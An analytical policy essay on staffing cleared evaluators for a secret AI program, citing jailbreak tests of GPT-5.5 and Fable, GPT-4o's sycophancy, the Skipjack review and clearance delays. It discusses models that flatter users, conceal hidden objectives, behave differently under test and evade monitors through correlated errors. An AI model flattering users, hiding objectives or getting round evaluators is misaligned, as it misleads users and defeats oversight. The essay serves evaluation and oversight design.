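UK AISI had already obtained a similar result before it tested Fable. In April 2026 its red team tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of work. The jailbreak succeeded on every malicious hacking request the team tried, including long tasks in which the model acts in several steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI had supplied those requests, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so "universal" here means that the jailbreak worked on the developer's own list of hacking requests. It might not have worked on questions about other subjects, such as pathogens.

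Six hours is a short time for safeguards to last, although those of some earlier models lasted only minutes. But the red team was unusually well prepared, because two months earlier the institute had developed an automated method that CNAS credits with making jailbreaks easier to find. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply the same method to Fable's safeguards and made some progress, but found no universal jailbreak. Fable's safeguards may have been stronger than GPT-5.5's, or the institute may have been better at using the method it invented. If the institute's skill explains the difference, a secret program could not get the same results just by clearing a few security engineers and giving them the institute's published work.

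Having many people try odd ideas probably still helps find jailbreaks, but the GPT-5.5 test suggests that a secret program would lose less by doing without them than one might expect. With a good team and proper access, it might find the important jailbreaks sooner than the public would.

OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the test, but a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying how well the final version held up. With a public product, anyone can attack the version the company shipped. In a secret program, a repair that the cleared team could not check would stay unchecked until the managers let the team back in, which they might be slow to do. Even a team with a good record can lose its access. In September 2026, Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had let the institute test Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest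 Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### The GPT-4o update

A jailbreak is easy to recognize because the model does something its developer has forbidden, but some faults are hard to recognize even when testers observe them directly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

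OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several kinds of checks that the update had passed. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety tests focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, but also covered how the model handled subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff spent a good deal of time just talking with the model. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version.

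Most of the automated results looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the update. Some staff testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none specifically reported sycophancy. No test used in the launch decision measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. The company launched the update on the strength of the good results, despite a few testers' unease.

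OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. It monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI does not distinguish between what it learned from users' complaints and what it learned from its own monitoring, but both depended on having released the model.

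About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. But the number of users is not a full explanation, since the trial users were also members of the public and their reactions were misleading. OpenAI was measuring, among other things, whether people gave a reply a thumbs-up and which of two replies they preferred, and people often like flattery. A larger trial with the same measurements might only have made the company more confident in its mistake. User ratings also featured in OpenAI's early explanation of the fault, which was that adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training had probably weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

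The testers in this case were company staff, and there is no reason to think a clearance would have helped them. A secret program could adopt the reforms OpenAI announced, which include testing for sycophancy, letting staff concerns block a launch even when the measurements look good, and adding an early trial for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. It would need these reforms because a model that tells a general that a poor plan is brilliant is dangerous, as is one that flatters a teenager. The program's own staff would be its only trial users, and if their approval fed into training, they could unknowingly teach the model to please them.

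### The Skipjack panel

The most direct precedent for cleared outside evaluators comes from encryption. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a system for encrypting telephone calls and data. It used Skipjack, a cipher designed by the NSA, built into a tamper-resistant part called the Clipper chip. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key in escrow so that police with legal authority could listen in. Critics suspected that the cipher was weak or had a backdoor, but they could not check because it was classified.

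The president therefore promised to let respected experts from outside the government see the cipher and report publicly on it. NIST invited 11 people, on condition that they obtain clearances and discuss their findings without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined, according to *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993). The five who accepted came from Sandia National Laboratories, Georgetown University and three companies, including AT&T, which was building a telephone device around the chip.

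The panel met for three days in June and three in July, and dated its report July 28, a little over five weeks after it first met. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes good cooperation. The cipher's designer explained every feature, the head of the NSA's evaluation team presented the team's results, and staff answered all the panel's questions. Between meetings, the members worked on separate tasks. Denning ran tests on a supercomputer at the NSA, and NSA staff helped to program and run them.

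The panel admitted that it had no time for a full evaluation of Skipjack, which would have taken many years of work. Dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break the cipher, and many had spent at least a year on it. The panel mostly reviewed how the NSA had designed and evaluated the cipher, and added some tests of its own.

The panel found no significant risk that brute force, which means trying every possible key, would break Skipjack in the next 30 to 40 years. A Skipjack key has 80 bits, compared with 56 for DES, the encryption standard that the panel used as a benchmark. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so Skipjack has 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, the 24 extra bits delay a brute-force attack by 36 years. The panel also found no significant risk of a shortcut, an attack much faster than brute force, and concluded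 that the cipher would remain strong even if its design became known.

All of this was about the cipher, but the panel recognized that users' security depended on the whole system, including the escrowed keys and the chips. It had begun to look at those parts and left them for a later report because some were still being designed. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a rival encryption system, had already complained in July that the experts would see only a portion of the software, and that there were "a million other places" to interfere with messages.

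The next important finding concerned one of the parts that the panel had put off. Matt Blaze was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories who had no access to the classified details. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), he recalls that NSA staff invited him to their headquarters, gave him samples of a related encryption device and agreed that he could publish what he found. He wondered how the device ensured that the government could always recover the key, and by April 1994 he had shown that someone could defeat this safeguard and still use the strong cipher.

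NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from June 1994, correctly said that the flaw did not expose users' messages. NIST also argued that exploiting the flaw took too long for ordinary telephone calls, and that government researchers had known about it and accepted it. If so, cleared people had not missed the flaw. However, the panel's interim report does not mention it, and the public heard about it from Blaze. Congress and taxpayers had good reason to know about it, because the government was presenting the system as a way to preserve wiretaps.

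Blaze was a specialist, not a typical member of the public, and he worked for the only company that built a full product around the system. But no one had given him a list of questions, and he went straight to the part of the system that he could examine and found interesting.

The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper, and the cipher's description went online on June 24. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) released their first analysis, *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, the next day, and within about a week they had an attack on a modified version of the cipher. Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, the journal version of later work by Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), showed how to break a 31-round version faster than by trying every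 key.

The attack did not break the full cipher, so the panel's main conclusion still held. Five people working for a few weeks had given the public a correct answer about a secret system, which is a success for cleared review. But they had not told anyone how narrow the cipher's security margin was. Outsiders worked that out with a technique that was new at the time, and they could start only once the cipher was no longer secret, five years after the panel reported.

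### Depth, breadth and what four cases can support

Small groups of experts with good access do well when they know what a failure looks like. UK AISI's red team knew what a jailbreak was, the Skipjack panel knew what it would mean to break a cipher, and both produced good answers quickly. A wider range of testers matters more when nobody has defined the failure yet, as with GPT-4o, or when someone has to choose which part of a large system to suspect. A secret program could provide considerable depth of testing, but that range would be much harder to achieve, because extra testers who work through the same checklist add little.

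The testers' checklist may be the easiest thing to improve. OpenAI wrote the list of requests for UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5, and its own launch tests for GPT-4o left out sycophancy. The Skipjack panel reported on the cipher before it had reviewed the escrow system. None of this required bad faith, and people running a program who wanted a favorable verdict could get one honestly by asking a narrow question. Someone judging an offer of cleared testing should ask which parts of the system the testers are not allowed to examine, and whether they can spend some of their time on their own questions.

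These cases cannot show how often cleared testers miss flaws. They are well known partly because something went wrong or caused an argument, and because outsiders eventually examined the systems. The public never hears about a serious flaw that a cleared team finds and the program quietly fixes, or about one the team misses in a system no outsider ever sees. Most of CAISI's evaluations, for instance, are missing from any comparison between cleared testers and outsiders.

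Even in these four cases, it is unclear what counts as a miss. UK AISI found a serious way through Fable's safeguards, but no one has reported that it found the one Amazon did. Government researchers may already have known about the flaw Blaze found. The GPT-4o testers partly noticed the problem. Depending on how strict the scoring is, the private testers had anywhere from zero to three misses. Calculating a miss rate would require a series of systems chosen before anyone knew the results, with both groups testing the same version and separately recording what they found.

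## Finding and clearing enough evaluators

Within hours, UK AISI's red team got past safeguards that had held against other testers, so a secret program might manage with far fewer testers than a public product has users. But it would first have to find people that skilled and get them security clearances. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States are not citizens, and few of those who are have ever needed a clearance.

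### Who is available

The government bodies that test frontier models are small. UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, according to Transformer's July 2026 news article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. UK AISI put its technical staff at more than 100 in 2025, so CAISI probably employs a few dozen people. METR and Apollo Research, the best-known outside evaluators, also employ dozens of people each. Together, the four employ a few hundred people, who already have commercial models to test.

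The difference in size may affect results. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have found some that nobody published. CAISI has also had trouble keeping leaders. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His replacement resigned a few months later, ABC News reported. If a secret program applied the same political test to its evaluators, it would lose people who could easily pass a background check.

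The citizenship requirement excludes many more people. Executive Order 12968, which has governed access to classified information since 1995, generally restricts clearances to US citizens, so a green card is not enough. Under a narrow exception called a limited access authorization, an agency with a compelling reason can let a noncitizen with special expertise see classified information for a specific project. The information must be of a kind that the United States would release to the person's own country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. For contractors, the exception covers information only up to Secret and excludes intelligence and nuclear weapons data, so it would not help a program that classified its model as Top Secret.

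*The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the think tank MacroPolo, is a reasonable starting point for estimating how many researchers the rule affects. It tracked researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at US institutions, 37% earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. A degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, since some people who studied abroad will have become US citizens and some who studied in the United States were foreign students.

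Even unclassified work can be closed to foreigners. NIST requires US citizenship for employment at CAISI, though its *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits. Export rules can also exclude foreigners, as when the June 2026 order barred even Anthropic's foreign staff from Fable and Mythos.

### Skills inside and outside the cleared world

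The shortage of cleared evaluators varies by field. The government already employs cleared specialists in hacking and in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the TRAINS task force draws on such experts, according to NIST. A secret program would have to compete with other agencies for these people, but it would not have to wait for their background checks.

Alignment and interpretability researchers mostly work at AI companies, universities and nonprofits, though there are exceptions such as Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models and is now CAISI's head of AI safety. These researchers know the most about finding hidden objectives and backdoors, which are among the problems that matter more in a secret program, but they are the least likely to hold clearances. Psychologists, sociologists and others who study how a model affects its users also mostly work outside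 government. The program would need them if it planned to give thousands of officials access to the model or use it on the public's benefit claims.

The program can use some outside expertise without clearing the experts. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a set of tests for chemistry risks developed in partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A cleared tester could run such a test on a secret model inside a compartment. However, Scale's chemists would never see the answers, so they could not notice that a question had confused the model or follow up with a better one.

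### A hypothetical funnel

Nobody has published a count of the people who could test a frontier model well. The numbers below are invented solely to show how a pool shrinks.

Suppose 2,000 people in the United States have the skills that the cleared workforce lacks. If 40% are citizens, 800 remain. If 30% of those are willing to do the work, 240 remain. If 90% of them get clearances, the program has 216 evaluators. The table changes one assumption at a time.

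| Assumption | Starting figure | Lower figure and result | Higher figure and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 2,000 | 1,000 gives 108 | 4,000 gives 432 |
| Share eligible by citizenship | 40% | 25% gives 135 | 60% gives 324 |
| Share of those willing | 30% | 10% gives 72 | 60% gives 432 |
| Share of those cleared | 90% | 70% gives 168 | 100% gives 240 |

With all four lower figures at once, the program gets about 18 people. With all four higher ones, it gets 1,440.

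The share of candidates who pass clearance matters least here. Their willingness to join matters a good deal, and the program can influence it. Some researchers would refuse to work on a secret military project at any salary, and in 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program. Others might come part-time, or for a year, or if they could keep publishing on other subjects. Pay matters too, though perhaps less than expected. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with bringing top technical people into government on salaries below the private sector's.

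The funnel yields 216 cleared evaluators. That is several times the few dozen people Kokotajlo expects to be checking a secret project's AI, but about 2% of the ten thousand outside researchers he wants. Clearing ten thousand at the same rates would require about 93,000 qualified people to start with, which is surely more than exist.

The difference is smaller in hours of work. If the 216 each worked 220 days a year, they would do as much testing as ten thousand people who each spent just under five days on it. Most of Kokotajlo's researchers would have other jobs, so five days might be about right for many of them. But 216 people working all year would have far fewer different ideas than ten thousand, and when a model did something strange, it would be less likely that any of them had seen it before.

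Money would also be a problem. Employing 216 evaluators would cost about $76 million a year, assuming $350,000 each, including overheads. Transformer reports that CAISI has about $15 million this year, part of it a loan. In May 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that CAISI needed up to $84 million to do everything the government had asked of it. That included $3.5 million for bringing frontier AI expertise into government, which would pay for ten people at the assumed rate. These sums are small compared with the cost of building a frontier model, so a secret program could afford its evaluators if its managers wanted them.

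### How someone gets cleared

An evaluator who wants a clearance cannot simply apply for one. The process has five stages.

1. **Sponsorship.** A government agency or an approved contractor has to state that the person's job requires access to classified information. An outside testing organization usually also needs a clearance for itself, and the government checks whether foreigners own or influence it. DCSA, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, aims to finish that check within 14 days in 90% of cases. Where it finds foreign influence, the organization then has to reduce it, and DCSA's target for this is an average of 45 days.
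2. **Forms.** The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts. Investigators reject 2.9% of submissions for faults such as missing fingerprints, and each rejection costs an average of 12.5 days.
3. **Investigation.** DCSA, which does most of the government's background investigations, checks records and interviews the candidate and people who know them.
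4. **Adjudication.** Officials weigh what the investigators found against a set of guidelines. Close relatives abroad or recent marijuana use can count against a candidate, and neither is rare among AI researchers.
5. **Approval for the compartment.** The program decides whether to admit the person, sometimes after a polygraph test. The government publishes no average time for this stage.

The rejection figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which covers April to June 2026. The council is the interagency body responsible to the president for vetting. Its report projects that vetting people for high-risk positions, including those with Top Secret clearances, will take an average of 146 days from start to finish, against a target of 75.

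But outside evaluators would probably be contractors, who wait longer for clearance. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site that covered a meeting with DCSA officials, an initial Top Secret clearance for a defense contractor's employee now takes an average of 243 days: 20 to get started, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. A Secret clearance takes an average of 197 days. The 243-day average is higher partly because it includes the slowest tenth of cases, which the 146-day figure leaves out. Evaluators with foreign relatives or unusual careers might well be in that slowest tenth.

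The backlog has started to grow again. The Performance Accountability Council's main report says DCSA had about 121,000 investigations pending, up from 101,000 a quarter earlier. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the number above 152,000 for the same quarter. The two documents may count different kinds of case, but the gap between the official figures is still concerning. GAO, the congressional auditor, had already warned in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) that clearance data had serious reliability problems.

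The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That one agency's queue is longer than the funnel's entire list of evaluators.

### Clearance times and model releases

The table compares the 30-day government review under Executive Order 14409 with the time it takes to get a tester through each route, assuming the paperwork and the review start on the same day.

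| Route | Average time | What it leaves of a 30-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer of an existing clearance within the Defense Department | 2 days | 28 days |
| Preliminary decision for a high-risk position | 24 days | 6 days |
| Full process for high-risk positions, fastest 90% of cases | 146 days | Nothing; the review ended almost four months earlier |
| Full process for a contractor's Top Secret clearance, all cases | 243 days | Nothing; the review ended about seven months earlier |

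Companies also release new models faster than evaluators can get clearances. If a sponsor had started a contractor's clearance process on June 9, 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, the average case would have finished on February 7, 2027. By then, Anthropic had long since moved on to Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. The evaluator could still be useful, since most of the skill carries over between models, but any plan to recruit experts for a specific model would have failed.

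A secret program has an advantage here, because it has no public release date and can start clearing people before training begins. With a year's notice, most of the delay would matter only when the model did something unexpected. If Tim Hua had needed a clearance before commenting on peralice's post about Fable 5.2, the comment would have arrived about eight months later.

Vetting may get faster. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that DCSA is using AI to make small decisions that it then passes to a human, and that an official described some background checks as going from "months to hours". Average times have fallen much less, with investigations for high-risk positions taking 82 days in the latest quarter, down from 108 in the quarter before. For contractors, adjudication now takes longer than the investigation, and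 faster record checks will not help much with difficult judgments, such as whether having a brother in Shanghai makes an applicant a security risk.

### Clearing people earlier, faster or only once

The most direct remedy is to clear a reserve of evaluators before anyone needs them. The Defense Department already counts people who are eligible for classified access but do not currently have it, so a reserve would not require a new legal category. JASON is a precedent. This group of several dozen academics, originally mostly physicists, has advised the government since 1960 and spends part of each summer on classified studies. Its members keep their university jobs, which is probably why the government can recruit them at all.

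A reserve costs money while it sits idle, and the sponsor has to justify clearing people who have no current task. Members have to report foreign travel and contacts, and accept lifelong limits on what they can publish about the work, even though they might never be called on, so the best people may decline. Someone also has to choose the members in advance, so a reserve does little for unforeseen problems unless the sponsor deliberately picks some people from unlikely fields.

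Interim clearances are quicker because agencies can make a preliminary decision from the forms, fingerprints and a few productive record checks, then let a person start work while the investigation continues. About 80% of new workers start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council, though only about half of the agencies supplied data. But people who start this way may not be allowed to see classified information, and an interim Top Secret clearance often does not give access to compartmented information. The program's managers would also take a bigger risk with each person. An interim clearance therefore suits less sensitive work, such as building test equipment or studying an unclassified model, until the full clearance is granted.

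Transferring an existing clearance avoids a new investigation, but the two-day average applies only inside the Defense Department. Neither the council nor GAO has reliable figures on how readily other agencies accept each other's clearances. The government also now monitors clearance holders continuously, and ClearanceJobs reports industry complaints that one unresolved alert can stop a person's move to a new program, with no deadline for resolving it. Transfers would work well for hackers and weapons scientists but would add few alignment researchers, few of whom hold clearances.

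### Vetted access without a clearance

In 2016 the Defense Department's Hack the Pentagon program invited hackers to attack five of its public websites. Participants had to be eligible to work in the United States and could not be on a sanctions list, and those who won bounties had to pass a background check. More than 1,400 people registered. In a little over three weeks, more than 250 of them sent in at least one report, and the department accepted 138 reports as genuine new vulnerabilities. The program cost about $150,000, roughly half of which went to the hackers. Ash Carter, then the defense secretary, estimated that an ordinary security contract for the same work would have cost more than $1 million.

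Those websites contained nothing secret, since anyone could already visit them. Later that year, the department used Synack, a company that runs private bounties, to test more sensitive systems. Synack interviews its hackers, tests their skills, checks their backgrounds and routes their attacks through its own network to record them. This gave the department fewer people than an open contest would have, but far more than it could have cleared in the same time.

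Anthropic's Project Glasswing, launched in April 2026, vetted organizations instead of individuals. It gave Mythos Preview to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. In June, the government, which had blocked Mythos 5, let Anthropic restore the model to more than 100 US companies and institutions. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the administration did not disclose how it would vet the recipients or why it would choose some over others. OpenAI's Sam Altman objected to the government picking an AI company's customers.

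Glasswing's members were using the model to test software, so anything they discovered about the model itself was incidental. A similar group could still be valuable to a secret program, because people using the model for their own work would provide something close to ordinary use, which testers in a secure room cannot.

Uncleared people cannot legally see classified information, however carefully a company has vetted them, so a program could use lighter vetting only if it kept part of the work unclassified. It might classify the weights, training methods and military results, and let a thousand vetted researchers question a version of the model through a monitored interface. Or it could give them an older or smaller model trained in the same way and hope that it had the same flaws. Either approach would reveal that the program existed and roughly how good its models were, so managers unwilling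 to reveal that much could not use lighter vetting. Some spies would probably get through the vetting as well, though they would get only the model's answers, not its weights.

### Allied evaluators

Britain could supply evaluators its government has already vetted. UK AISI probably has the best public record of any government tester, and it has links to the intelligence services. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. CAISI and UK AISI have agreed to share research and testing, and NIST lists joint work by the two. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar institutes. Most of these would have less to offer a secret program.

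American officials would first have to decide that Britain could see the material. If they believed the model gave the United States a decisive advantage, they might not want even allies to learn how it worked. In 1946, Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets for more than a decade, even though British scientists had helped build the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. UK AISI also has no legal power to demand a model from a company, much less from a foreign government, so its access would last only as long as American officials allowed it. But allied testers' careers do not depend on the program's managers, so they might be more willing to report bad news.

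### AI agents as testers

An AI agent needs no background check, and a program could run thousands of them on a model within a day of the model finishing training. Agents already do a good deal of testing. For example, UK AISI has an automated method for finding jailbreaks, and developers rely on AI to search collections of transcripts too large for any human team to read. Agents could make up much of the difference in testing volume between 216 people and ten thousand.

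A secret program's most capable testing agent would probably be a copy of the secret model itself. Whether the copy would overlook its own faults depends on how it recognizes them. If it is trying to make the model write a working attack on a piece of software, it can run the attack and see whether it works. The copy's poor judgment would matter little, and its familiarity with the model's habits might even help. But if the fault is flattery of the kind GPT-4o developed, a copy trained on the same ratings might rate the flattering reply higher. Similarly, if the model wrongly classifies a dangerous recipe as harmless, the copy will tend to make the same mistake and mark the answer as safe.

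A hidden objective is worse, because a copy used as the tester might share it and have a reason to conceal it. Researchers could give the copy different instructions or train it further, but they could not be sure this had removed the objective, since they would not know what it was.

Using a different developer's model helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared several hundred models on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. Both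 studies used models much weaker than today's, and missing a backdoor is different from getting a multiple-choice question wrong. Still, the results are a good reason to use several unrelated models, including old ones, and not to count ten agents' agreement as ten separate opinions.

In 2025, Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a Claude model and tested whether agents, also built on Claude, could find it. A single agent identified it in 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Presumably, current agents would be better at finding such an objective, and a current model that tried to hide one would be better at hiding it. The experiment also did not test the most worrying case, in which the agents share the hidden objective.

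Agents create their own security problem. To compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, an agent might have to read logs from several compartments, and a human tester would need separate approval for each. This makes agents attractive as a way around need-to-know rules, but an agent with that much access is dangerous if it acts against its operators or somebody steals its notes.

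People would still have to read what the agents flagged. Suppose agents held a million conversations with a model and flagged 1% as suspicious, and a cleared evaluator needed 15 minutes to judge each flagged conversation. Reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours, or about 15 people working full-time for a month, which even a small staff could manage. Reviewing the 990,000 conversations that the agents passed as harmless would take the same 15 people more than eight years, so nobody would read more than a sample of them.

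## Access through national laboratories and embedded teams

After evaluators are cleared, someone must still decide what they may access, for how long and with whose help. Two existing arrangements offer a starting point. A *user facility* is a government laboratory installation that outside scientists may use after their proposals pass review, which brings in many people with their own questions. An embedded assessment places a few people deep inside one organization. A secret program would need something like both, and the user facility would be harder to copy.

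### How a user facility works

The Energy Department's Office of Science supports 28 user facilities by its recent count, including X-ray sources, neutron sources and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Roughly 40,000 researchers use them each year. For example, a chemist who wants to watch a battery material change as it charges needs a brighter X-ray beam than any university owns.

1. The facility calls for proposals, usually two or three times a year. She sends in a few pages on what she wants to measure and why she needs this machine.
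2. Scientists from outside the facility score the proposals on merit, while staff check that each experiment is feasible and safe.
3. The facility gives time to the proposals with the best scores. Popular instruments attract far more requests than they can fit, so she might get three days.
4. She signs a user agreement, takes safety training and turns up with her samples. A staff scientist who knows the instrument helps her set up and often ends up as a co-author.
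5. She pays nothing for the beam if she intends to publish. A company that wants to keep its results to itself pays the full cost.

Merit decides who gets in, whatever the applicant's nationality or employer, though foreign visitors also have to pass a security check.

The laboratories' supercomputers are the closest match to what an AI program would share. On the largest, about 60% of the available computing time goes to projects that win an open, peer-reviewed competition. Most of the rest goes to the department's own priorities, and the laboratory keeps a small share for quick or exploratory work.

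### Outsiders at a weapons laboratory

None of that involves many secrets. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is a harder case. It fires 192 laser beams at a tiny target, and in December 2022 it achieved the first controlled fusion reaction to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, pays for NIF mainly to let physicists study the conditions inside an exploding bomb without exploding one. But NIF also runs a discovery science program for outsiders, including foreigners.

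The outsiders apply much as the chemist did. A committee of outside experts ranks the proposals, and the laboratory's managers schedule the winners. The winners often wait a year or more while Livermore staff help them design and build their targets. Livermore's operators fire the laser, and the visitors take their data home and publish. One team squeezed diamond to about 14 times the pressure at the center of the Earth to study conditions inside giant planets.

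Users see their own targets, their own data and whatever information about the laser they need to interpret that data. They do not see the weapons experiments or the computer codes that weapon designers use, and data from classified shots go to separate computers. Discovery science gets less than a tenth of the laser's time, and most of the rest goes to fusion and weapons physics.

This works because the government has decided which parts of the science are secret. The Energy Department kept much of the physics of laser fusion targets classified until December 1993, when it released most of it. What a user may publish now depends largely on the subject of the experiment, so the diamond measurements could appear in a journal, but similar measurements on plutonium might not. Nobody has made such a distinction for a secret AI model, and until somebody does, an outside user could not know which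 results they would be allowed to publish.

### A user facility for a secret model

The design below is invented, but its parts come from real facilities. Suppose a computer scientist at a public university belongs to a reserve of cleared researchers. She wants to know whether the model works less carefully when it believes nobody will read its logs.

A researcher applying for access doesn't know any secrets yet, so she can write her proposal without them. A panel of outside researchers, most of them without clearances, can then score it on whether the question matters and whether the method could answer it. A smaller cleared panel works out which version of the model and which compartments she needs. The program's managers may object in writing that the experiment would break something or expose an intelligence source, but they get no vote on merit, because a vote would let them help choose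 which of their own mistakes researchers look for.

X-ray sources count beam time in eight-hour shifts. Beam time on a model would have to be a bundle of things:

- a named version of the model, which the program promises to keep running until the work is finished and someone else has had a chance to repeat it
- a number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a speed at which she can use them
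- permissions, such as turning the safeguards off or giving the model tools
- hours of help from a staff member who knows the system

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI that used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. If a typical project cost as much, 100 projects a year would cost $40 million, more than two and a half times CAISI's entire funding this year. A program that owned its computers would pay less. It could split computing time as it is split on the supercomputers, with 60% for outsiders' own proposals, 30% for tests that the program requests, and 10% for unexpected needs. It would need that 10% because a call for proposals every six months is too slow when Anthropic can go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in about five months.

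When she finishes, she can release her method immediately because it describes nothing secret. She can release her main finding after a classification review, perhaps in vaguer form, but the transcripts must stay in the building. The program should set these rules before she starts, while nobody knows whether her results will be embarrassing.

Foreign researchers are harder to include. Since April 2025 the law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nonpublic areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless officials grant a waiver, and a program classified as Top Secret would also exclude nearly all other noncitizens. Many X-ray sources let users mail in samples for staff to run, and a similar arrangement would partly solve the problem. A researcher in Toronto could develop a test on an open-weight model and send it in. Cleared staff would run it on the secret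 model and send back the agreed results, which might be only a pass or a fail. She would never see the model's answers, so she could not follow up on a strange one.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Researchers use NIF to study nature, and findings such as how diamond behaves under pressure reveal little about American weapons. At the hypothetical facility, users would study the secret system itself. From a published finding that the model deceives its operators in 3% of long tasks, a rival could learn how good the model is, how it goes wrong and perhaps how to exploit it. The usual arrangement, in which users get free time on the machine in return for publishing, would therefore fail for most of the results that matter.

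It would also be harder to attract good people. Scientists wait for beam time because it leads to papers, which help their careers. An evaluator might wait a year for a month of testing and then be unable to tell a hiring committee what came of it.

The staff's interests also differ. At an X-ray source, the scientist who runs the instrument shares the credit when a user's experiment succeeds. In the secret program, a successful experiment may delay the staff member's own project, so users would need help from people who do not report to the team that trained the model. Unlike a laser, a model may also behave differently when it detects that a visitor is testing it.

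The analogy with NIF works much better for visitors who use the model in their own research than for visitors who test it. Like NIF, a secret program could let scientists use its machine for their own work in chemistry, mathematics or materials, which would replace some of the ordinary use that the program lacks. The three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) employ about 40,000 people. Many of them hold a Q clearance, the Energy Department's rough equivalent of Top Secret, and would need only admission to the compartment. The laboratories' staff are not representative of the public, since they include a great many physicists and very few teenagers, but they do far more varied work than the program's own engineers.

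### What the laboratories already do with frontier models

Scientists at the national laboratories already use frontier models on a large scale. In February 2025, more than 1,000 of them at nine laboratories spent a day trying models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own research. A month earlier, OpenAI had agreed to install its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer shared with scientists at Livermore and Sandia. Venado later moved to a classified network. So a weapons laboratory can host a frontier model and give a large cleared workforce access to it. It is not publicly known whether anyone systematically collects these users' complaints, and unless someone does, wide use reveals little about the model.

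Testing has been narrower. In 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a study of how much GPT-4o helps people with tasks in a biology laboratory. The most relevant case for a secret program is the NNSA's work on Claude. Anthropic put a copy of the model in a Top Secret environment, and from April 2024 the agency's specialists tested whether it would help someone develop a nuclear weapon. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published the results.

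The NNSA and Anthropic did publish some results of their work. Because the specialists could not share classified knowledge and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations, the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs that it could share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones. On artificial test conversations, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. It did raise some on real conversations, because events in the Middle East had prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons.

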